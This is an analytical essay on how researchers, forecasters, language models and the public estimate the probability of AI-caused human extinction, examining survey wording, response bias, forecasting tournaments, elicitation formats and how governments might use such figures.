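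Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money went to the respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the funders. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so others can check the calculations.

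This is a good reply to the suspicion that somebody tampered with the results, but not to the milder complaint that donors influence which questions researchers can afford to ask. A foundation worried about extinction is more likely to pay for a survey about extinction than for one about AI and housing benefits.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts. The objection about assuming HLMI applies to the "extremely bad" item but not to the three direct questions, where a person who thought HLMI impossible could enter 0%.

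Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. His objection is reasonable, since people who imagine different events are not really estimating the same thing. But a more specific question might not have produced lower estimates, because the wording that mentioned loss of control produced the highest ones.

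Grace responds to the general criticism that the questions were leading by noting that half the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Asking for a percentage may still suggest that the answer shouldn't be tiny. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the format reduced people's estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million, and they admit that a smaller version of this effect could apply to their own respondents.

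The survey's forecasts of dates are another reason for caution. Some respondents forecast when HLMI, which is defined by *tasks*, would arrive, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. These should be nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. If such a small change in wording can move a forecast by almost 70 years, the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% risk deserves little weight.

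Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts estimated that the whole survey took a typical person 16 minutes, so he is surely right. Grace agrees that the answers are not reliable forecasts, but thinks they are still useful for testing the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Rough answers are good enough for that, and they show that the claim was false by 2023.

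### Who answers and who doesn't

About 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not reply. Grace points out that this is normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a typical response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

However, a survey with a normal response rate can still be misleading. In this one, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. With a 15% response rate, the true share among all the researchers could range from about 6%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to 91%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone isn't enough to rule them out, so it matters whether the people who replied were different from those who didn't.

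Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had replied to the survey and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, women were 66% as likely, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The result for highly cited researchers fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people with less email would be more likely to answer.

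These gaps seem to have had little effect on the results. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both universities and industry. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia were slightly less likely to reply and gave a median of 10%, so including more of them would have raised the estimates.

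Opinions could still affect who replies, even if jobs and citations don't matter much. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it less. If the less worried group were only 73% as likely to reply as the more worried group, the two would be equally common among all the researchers on the list, and any larger gap in response rates would put the true median below 5%. A gap of that size is plausible, since the gaps for industry researchers, women and highly cited researchers were all larger. The finding that the median is 5% or more is therefore less certain than it seems, though the true median might fall only to 3% or 4%.

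Grace gives several reasons to doubt there was such a gap. The invitation was vague, so most people would not have known that the survey asked about extinction. The survey first mentioned it on the third page, and about 95% of those who answered anything continued to the end, so few people can have quit because of it. AI safety researchers probably replied more often than others, but only 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

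Her most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. They said they could not remember thinking about it, or that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who has barely thought about AI risk is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it, so committed believers cannot explain the 5%.

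But this evidence is weaker for people at the other extreme. Researchers who consider the subject silly might avoid surveys about it, as Dreyfus and Dietterich did, and their absence would raise the median even if no campaigner took part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked what such surveys might lead to, such as calls to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks.

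People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried. The difference looks even bigger in one table in the preprint, where 71% of this group gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table shows a median of 5% for the same outcome in what appears to be the same group. Both figures can't be right, because a median of 5% means at least half the group answered 5% or less.

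A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' illustrated summary, suggested that AI Impacts invite a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offer them more money, perhaps $100 each, in the hope of a much higher response rate. Grace also thinks it would help to pay some people far more than $50 and see whether their answers differed. That would be much more informative than arguing about who might not have responded.

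The AI Impacts survey covers people who publish at six mostly technical venues. Mitchell criticizes it for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, a gap that even a perfect response rate would not fix. Researchers who study how AI affects society could have quite different views.

### Did they mean extinction?

Grace's own main reservation is that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% answer is for extinction itself. None of the questions is about extinction alone, because she is interested in anything that would effectively end humanity.

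In AI Impacts' list of questions and answers, Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction is a small part of these estimates. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. If literal extinction made up a quarter of a typical 5% answer, that researcher's estimate of extinction would be 1.25%, and if it made up a tenth, 0.5%. Both are at least fifty times LeCun's figure, but far below the 5% in the news reports.

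AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so its survey is better evidence that many researchers think AI could go disastrously wrong than that they expect it to kill everyone. Asking about the two outcomes separately could clarify which one researchers have in mind.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities because they thought that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

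O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis uses 4,260 completed replies, about 4% of the people invited. Their sample is larger than AI Impacts's but represents a much smaller share of those invited, and they accept that the people who chose to reply are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

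Researchers sorted the 3,718 answers to the question about worries into categories by hand. Malicious use of AI was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of answers, and hype in 5.1%.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from this that they mostly aren't. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, calls the results a corrective to the media's interest in extinction. But the question let people name only one worry, and someone can be concerned about a danger without putting it first. Another 4% of answers were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and 1% were about disempowerment. Adding these to the 3.4% gives up to 8.4% who named something close to what AI Impacts asked about, or fewer if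 some answers were in more than one category.

The 3% and the 5% are compatible, since one is a share of people and the other is a probability. Still, if a typical researcher sincerely believed that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, it would be strange for so few to find this more worrying than fake news. Researchers may be thinking of something milder than extinction, or of something far in the future, or they may have written 5% without much thought. Any of these explanations would make the AI Impacts figure less alarming than it looks.

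Similarly, in AI Impacts' own survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. That was the highest share for any of the eleven possible problems Grace and colleagues asked about.

Even among researchers who expect very powerful AI, few name extinction as their main worry. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Only about 5% of that half named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the rest. In the whole sample, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

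### Choosing the experts

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine gave 70% or more.

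The organisers warned that their respondents had probably already decided that the danger was serious enough to build a career around. One reader complained that the invitations also favoured people with particular views, and that the results would mostly amplify those views. Even in this group, not everyone predicted extinction. One respondent put its probability below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Nearly three quarters of respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over.

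Audiences can be even more worried than researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, attendees' mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5%. The median was in the 40–60% range.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek AI association, 2013 | Existential catastrophe, if HLMI exists | not given | 6% |
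| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | Existential catastrophe, if HLMI exists | not given | 8% |
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AGI conference attendees, 2012 | Existential catastrophe, if HLMI exists | not given | 24% |
| Existential-security summit, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |

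The surveys were done at different times and asked different questions, so some of the gaps in the table are not due to who answered. But Müller and Bostrom asked all their groups the same question within about six months, and the people at AGI conferences still gave a figure four times as high as the Greek researchers did.

The summit's figure deserves some weight because the people there have spent more time on the subject than almost anyone else, which would count in their favour in most fields. But they were also selected for being worried. A person who finds the danger implausible after a month's reading is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so the specialists who remain will tend to be believers whether the arguments are good or bad. Researchers who publish at technical conferences were not selected for their opinions about extinction, but someone can be good at building AI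 systems without knowing how governments would react to a dangerous one.

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers varied far less than the human researchers' did. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have already written. A chatbot's estimate may therefore repeat the survey results rather than provide independent evidence.

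## Forecasting tournaments and the trouble with small probabilities

AI Impacts' survey took a typical researcher about 16 minutes, so critics could reasonably call the answers hasty. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for much more thought in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Slightly more than half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers.

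### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their figures. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

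The organisers could not reward forecasters for being right about events as distant as 2100, and especially not about extinction, which would leave nobody to reward. For dates after 2030, they instead rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. They also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates found most useful.

The table shows the median answers on AI, as published by the institute and Rose Hadshar. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people being left.

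| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. When later asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

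The experts' 3% comes from only 29 people, who were not a random sample of AI experts. About 42% of the experts on all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A commenter there added that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers may well take the danger more seriously than those who aren't.

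The superforecasters' figure has its own weakness. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction, and the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088%. This isn't reassuring, because predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what will happen. The superforecasters also did better than the experts only at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

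### Four months of argument

Before anyone discussed the subject, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger thinks persuasion was "largely a wash". The experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to their opponents' arguments.

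Some of the debates made no progress. An expert would cite Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would ask why anybody should trust one philosopher's opinion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people were looking for evidence for what they already believed, since nobody expected to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

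Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue in written comments, and one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Better conversations would probably have helped only a little. The institute later brought together 22 people, some sceptical and some worried, for a more structured discussion, and their views hardly converged either (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

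### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the near future, and the answers to 38 of them are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Averaged across that result and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

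Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and the typical participant did worse than they would have by simply predicting that nothing would change.

Forecasters may also do better on AI when they look only a year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

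If the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, they may also have been wrong about the danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Faster progress would therefore probably raise the superforecasters' estimates, but the two groups would still be far apart because they also disagree about what AGI would do.

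The people with the best short-range forecasting records don't agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. So neither the superforecasters' success at predicting elections or test scores nor the experts' better guesses about AI progress is a good reason to trust their respective extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

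### Newer figures

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which is due to run for three years and includes computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry. As in any survey, the wording of the questions needs care. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* explain that it revised its first report after readers noticed that the report had misdescribed a question asking people to predict a future group judgement.

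In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median estimate was 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

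The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size at 12% without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel put it at 10% even when told to assume rapid progress, which suggests that the 30 AI experts who answered in 2022 were unusually worried, though opinions may also have changed. Both figures are for catastrophe, not extinction. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the newer panel, its extinction estimate would be about 2.5%, but nobody on the panel gave that answer.

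The usual order reversed for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI will probably cause a disaster of this size, but they doubt that the damage would reach most or all of humanity.

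### From 2% to one in 30 million

Most research on forecasting uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. A 3% chance is a thousand times larger than a 0.003% chance, but both can feel "unlikely".

The institute tested how much this could matter by surveying several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was at first 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. Karger and his colleagues then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their real probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median dropped to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

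The respondents had learned nothing new about AI. But the second survey changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell which one caused the drop. The form of the answer may explain part of it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone who wants to say that a danger is small may be happy with 1%, but feel that "1 in 100" sounds far too high.

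The examples probably affected people's answers too. When the researchers removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have meant that extinction was less likely than anything else mentioned, without having a particular number in mind. If so, the estimate of 1 in 30 million was no more carefully considered than the estimate of 2%.

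Extremely low figures also call for caution because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an expert's calculation of a tiny risk assumes that the underlying argument is sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly 300 times the original figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so anyone defending the figure of 1 in 30 million has to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning.

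### Does this undermine the researchers' 5%?

The experiment is an obvious problem for surveys that ask for percentages. Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for doubting that the researchers' 5% really means something tiny:

- A person whose true estimate was 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if these were also confused attempts to express minute probabilities.
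- She knows of only one experiment that found such a large effect, and even if others confirm it, the lower answers may not be more accurate.
- People who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had more time to compare it with other unlikely events, give similar or slightly higher figures.

The argument about rounding is the weakest, because the public's first answer was 2%, and rounding 1 in 30 million wouldn't produce that either. People may instead choose a small percentage because it sounds modest. The high answers are harder to dismiss, since a researcher who writes 50% is unlikely to mean "almost impossible". The experience of people who have thought about the subject also deserves some weight, though some of them probably studied it because they were already worried.

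An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If a new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate only a thousandfold, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

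As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on either group. Asking half of a large group of AI researchers for a percentage and the other half for a "1 in X" estimate would be cheap, and would do more to settle this than further argument. Karger also wants to test different formats on risks that researchers can measure, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to see which produces the most accurate answers. The format that works best for those risks might not work best for extinction, but it would be a better starting point than one chosen out of habit.

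### Why safe years won't settle it

When people disagree about a small probability, the passage of time does little to show who is right. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% and another at 0.4%, and both spread it evenly over the roughly 75 years left. The chance of surviving the next ten years is then 99.3% on the first view (0.95^(10/75)) and 99.95% on the second (0.996^(10/75)). Both people expect the decade to pass safely, so a safe decade would barely favor one estimate over the other.

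Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, ten safe years multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by 0.993 divided by 0.9995, or about 0.994. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 49.8%. If humanity reached 2100 safely, that would fall only to 48.8%. At this rate, it would take more than 3,600 safe years to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one.

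The next few years are even less informative under the actual forecasts, because both groups in the tournament put most of the risk after 2050. Surviving until 2030 would barely change the odds favoring the experts' view over the superforecasters', multiplying them by about 0.9998.

Insurers can distinguish small probabilities because they have many cases. If 100 similar events each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be about 5%. If each had a 0.4% chance, it would be 67%. We could therefore learn a good deal about which figure was right by observing 100 cases, but we can't do this for human extinction because it can happen only once.

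Time is a much better test of extreme predictions than of modest ones. If someone gives extinction a 50% chance within ten years, ten years without extinction will halve the odds in favour of their view over the view that the risk is negligible. The same ten years would do almost nothing to settle the dispute between 5% and 0.4%.

### Can governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably treat all this as support for their position. In the subtitle of their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they complain of speculation being "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A figure such as 0.38% looks like a measurement, and once it is in a government report, few readers will ask how the forecasters were chosen or how the question was asked. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend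 much time on the risk of an alien invasion.

But ignoring aliens is also a bet, and it makes sense only if an invasion is extremely unlikely. Grace makes this reply in AI Impacts' FAQ, where she says that every policy decision relies on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. Karger similarly told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to discuss but rarely say how large they think it is. An estimate is easier for other people to dispute when it is stated as a number.

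An invented example shows how a decision can imply a probability. A country of 300 million people is considering a safety rule that would cost $60 billion and remove one hundredth of any risk of AI killing everyone. The government values each life at $10 million, and so the whole population at $3,000 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is assuming that the risk is lower than that, even if she has never mentioned a probability.

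| Estimate of extinction risk | Value of the rule |
|---|---|
| AI experts, 3% | $900 billion |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $114 billion |
| Public, "1 in X" format, 1 in 30 million | $1 million |

In this example, the decision depends on the format of the question, not on the long argument between experts and superforecasters, because either group's estimate would justify the rule. This is a good reason to compare a proposal with a wide range of estimates instead of choosing one, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A reader quoting them on their website, Normal Tech, agrees that policies should suit "a range of possible estimates", but argues that if nobody can trust the forecasts, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

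Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the rule's assumed effect, removing one hundredth of the risk, is as much of a guess as the risk itself. If the rule actually made AI more dangerous, a higher probability of extinction would be a stronger reason to reject it. A government can't avoid relying on guesses, but it can rely on them less by choosing rules that would be useful for other reasons too.

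### Asking 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting and allowed any number of decimal places. The models disagreed far less than human researchers do, so their median might seem to avoid these difficulties. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

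AI systems have also become good forecasters. In July 2026, several had probably caught up with superforecasters on a test of short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But one of those systems searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts, while Kauk's models had no web access. And if short-range accuracy is such a poor guide to which humans to believe on extinction, there is no obvious reason to think it is a better guide to whether to believe machines.

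The models' agreement is much less impressive than it looks because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including published surveys, p(doom) figures and perhaps the question Kauk asked. Their developers then trained them further in broadly similar ways. Ten percent lies between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, about where one would expect a blend of published opinions to fall. Only some of the models' explanations cited surveys or experts, but a model can repeat a figure it has learned without citing the source.

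Agreement among judges is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If *n* judges are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average of 241 models is therefore about as accurate as that of two independent judges if the correlation is 0.5, and hardly more accurate than a single judge if it is 0.9. Nobody knows the real correlation, but models with so much shared training are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

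Two patterns in the results are harder to interpret. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models agreed more closely with one another, but their estimates were no higher. Kauk says the models might be starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but that newer ones might also agree because they share more training data. One way to find out would be to train a model without any published estimates of the risk, then ask it the same question.

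## What opinion polls of the public find

Polling companies usually ask people whether they are concerned about AI, whether they think extinction is likely, or which disasters might end humanity. They rarely ask for the probability that AI will kill everyone. The share of Americans who appear to fear AI ranges from 4% to 73%, depending mainly on the question. Because few respondents have studied the subject, these figures are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, though better evidence of how common the fear is and how much it matters to the people who have it.

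### Whether people are concerned

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six per cent were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). But the question came after two others that could have alarmed people, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

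After complaints about this, YouGov asked again later that month, with 1,000 respondents. It dropped the question about intelligence, asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but 46% were again very or somewhat concerned, so the earlier questions had evidently made little difference.

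The word "concerned" is a bigger problem. The research group Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person who uses it might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that she often worries about it. The group therefore asked 2,444 American adults, also in April 2023, how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Because the question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, the share who worried a lot about extinction must have been even smaller.

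The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It reports that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure three years earlier was 46%, but its question was about AI ending the human race, not just possibly threatening it. A person who is sure that humanity would survive could still be concerned about the threat.

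### Whether people think it likely

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Three months later, between September 13 and 15, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds".

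The gap of 36 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, since Public First's margin of error was only 2.2 points. Opinion may have shifted between June and September, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording, because people can call a risk moderate without thinking it likely. If we count only the people who chose "significant" or "almost certain", Public First's figure falls to 37%, much closer to the 27% in *The Argument*'s poll.

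One person can give worried answers to some of these questions and calm answers to others without changing her mind. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually kill everyone can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, and *The Argument* that extinction isn't likely.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would say exactly zero. If half the public put the risk at 15% or more, a majority could easily call it at least moderate. Far fewer would call it likely if they took that word to mean more than 50%.

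The time period in the question also affects the answers. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which set no time limit, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked the same group of people about two periods. 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next 10. The two organisations offered different answer options, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop from 44% to 22%.

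Some changes in wording have little effect on poll results. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also mentioned their critics. How a poll describes AI may matter more. In January 2023, only 9% of respondents to a Monmouth University poll expected AI to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll three months later, 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. Rethink Priorities also offered a wider range of answers, and it was not certain what had caused the gap.

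News headlines can also distort poll results. Landymore (2026) reports the *Politico* poll accurately, including the 22% who saw a very small risk or none, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But there is a majority only if people who chose "moderate" are counted as terrified, and even someone who thinks the risk is significant may not be frightened.

Public First also asked about the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Most people therefore don't share Jordan's or Huang's suspicions, but the public has no special insight into executives' motives, so the poll doesn't refute them. People can also believe the warnings are sincere without trusting the companies. In Quinnipiac's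 poll two weeks later, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### AI on a list of doomsdays

A figure for AI is hard to interpret without figures for other dangers, so the table compares them. The first two columns show answers to YouGov's second poll in April 2023, which asked about each cause separately. The last column shows answers from August 2025, when YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 American citizens a list of causes and asked them to choose up to three that were most likely to make humanity extinct.

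| Possible cause | Concerned, 2023 | At least somewhat likely, 2023 | Among the three likeliest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 70% | 55% |
| World war | 66% | 67% | not listed |
| A pandemic | 53% | not given | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | not given | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 44% | 16% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 62% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | not given | 22% |
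| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% | not listed |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% | 2% |

In 2023, a quarter of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that aliens would wipe out humanity. Some may have meant it, but others probably showed acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever a question suggests. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes.

The order of the questions provides more evidence of this. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% were concerned. A few questions later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, although AI is only one of the ways humanity could end. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. AI researchers made the same kind of mistake when AI Impacts asked them about losing control.

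Respondents also seem to have meant less by "likely" than people usually do. The shares who called nuclear weapons, an act of God, AI and aliens likely causes add up to 201%, so the average respondent called about two of the four likely. Only one cause can kill the last human, so anyone who called two likely either meant something weaker than "more likely than not" or hadn't thought about how the answers fit together.

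The 19-point gap between AI (44%) and aliens (25%) would measure real belief in the danger from AI only if everyone who said yes to aliens was agreeing automatically and nobody else was. The 2025 poll offers a better check because people could choose only three causes from its list. The figure for aliens was 92% lower than in 2023, at 2%, while the figure for AI was 64% lower and the one for nuclear weapons only 21% lower. These comparisons are rough because the polls were more than two years apart and the second question was stricter. They suggest that the public's fear of AI is much more than a habit of saying yes, but that people are less committed to it than to their fear of nuclear war.

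Even fewer people choose AI when they can pick only one cause of human extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% of American adults would name it as the most likely cause, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI.

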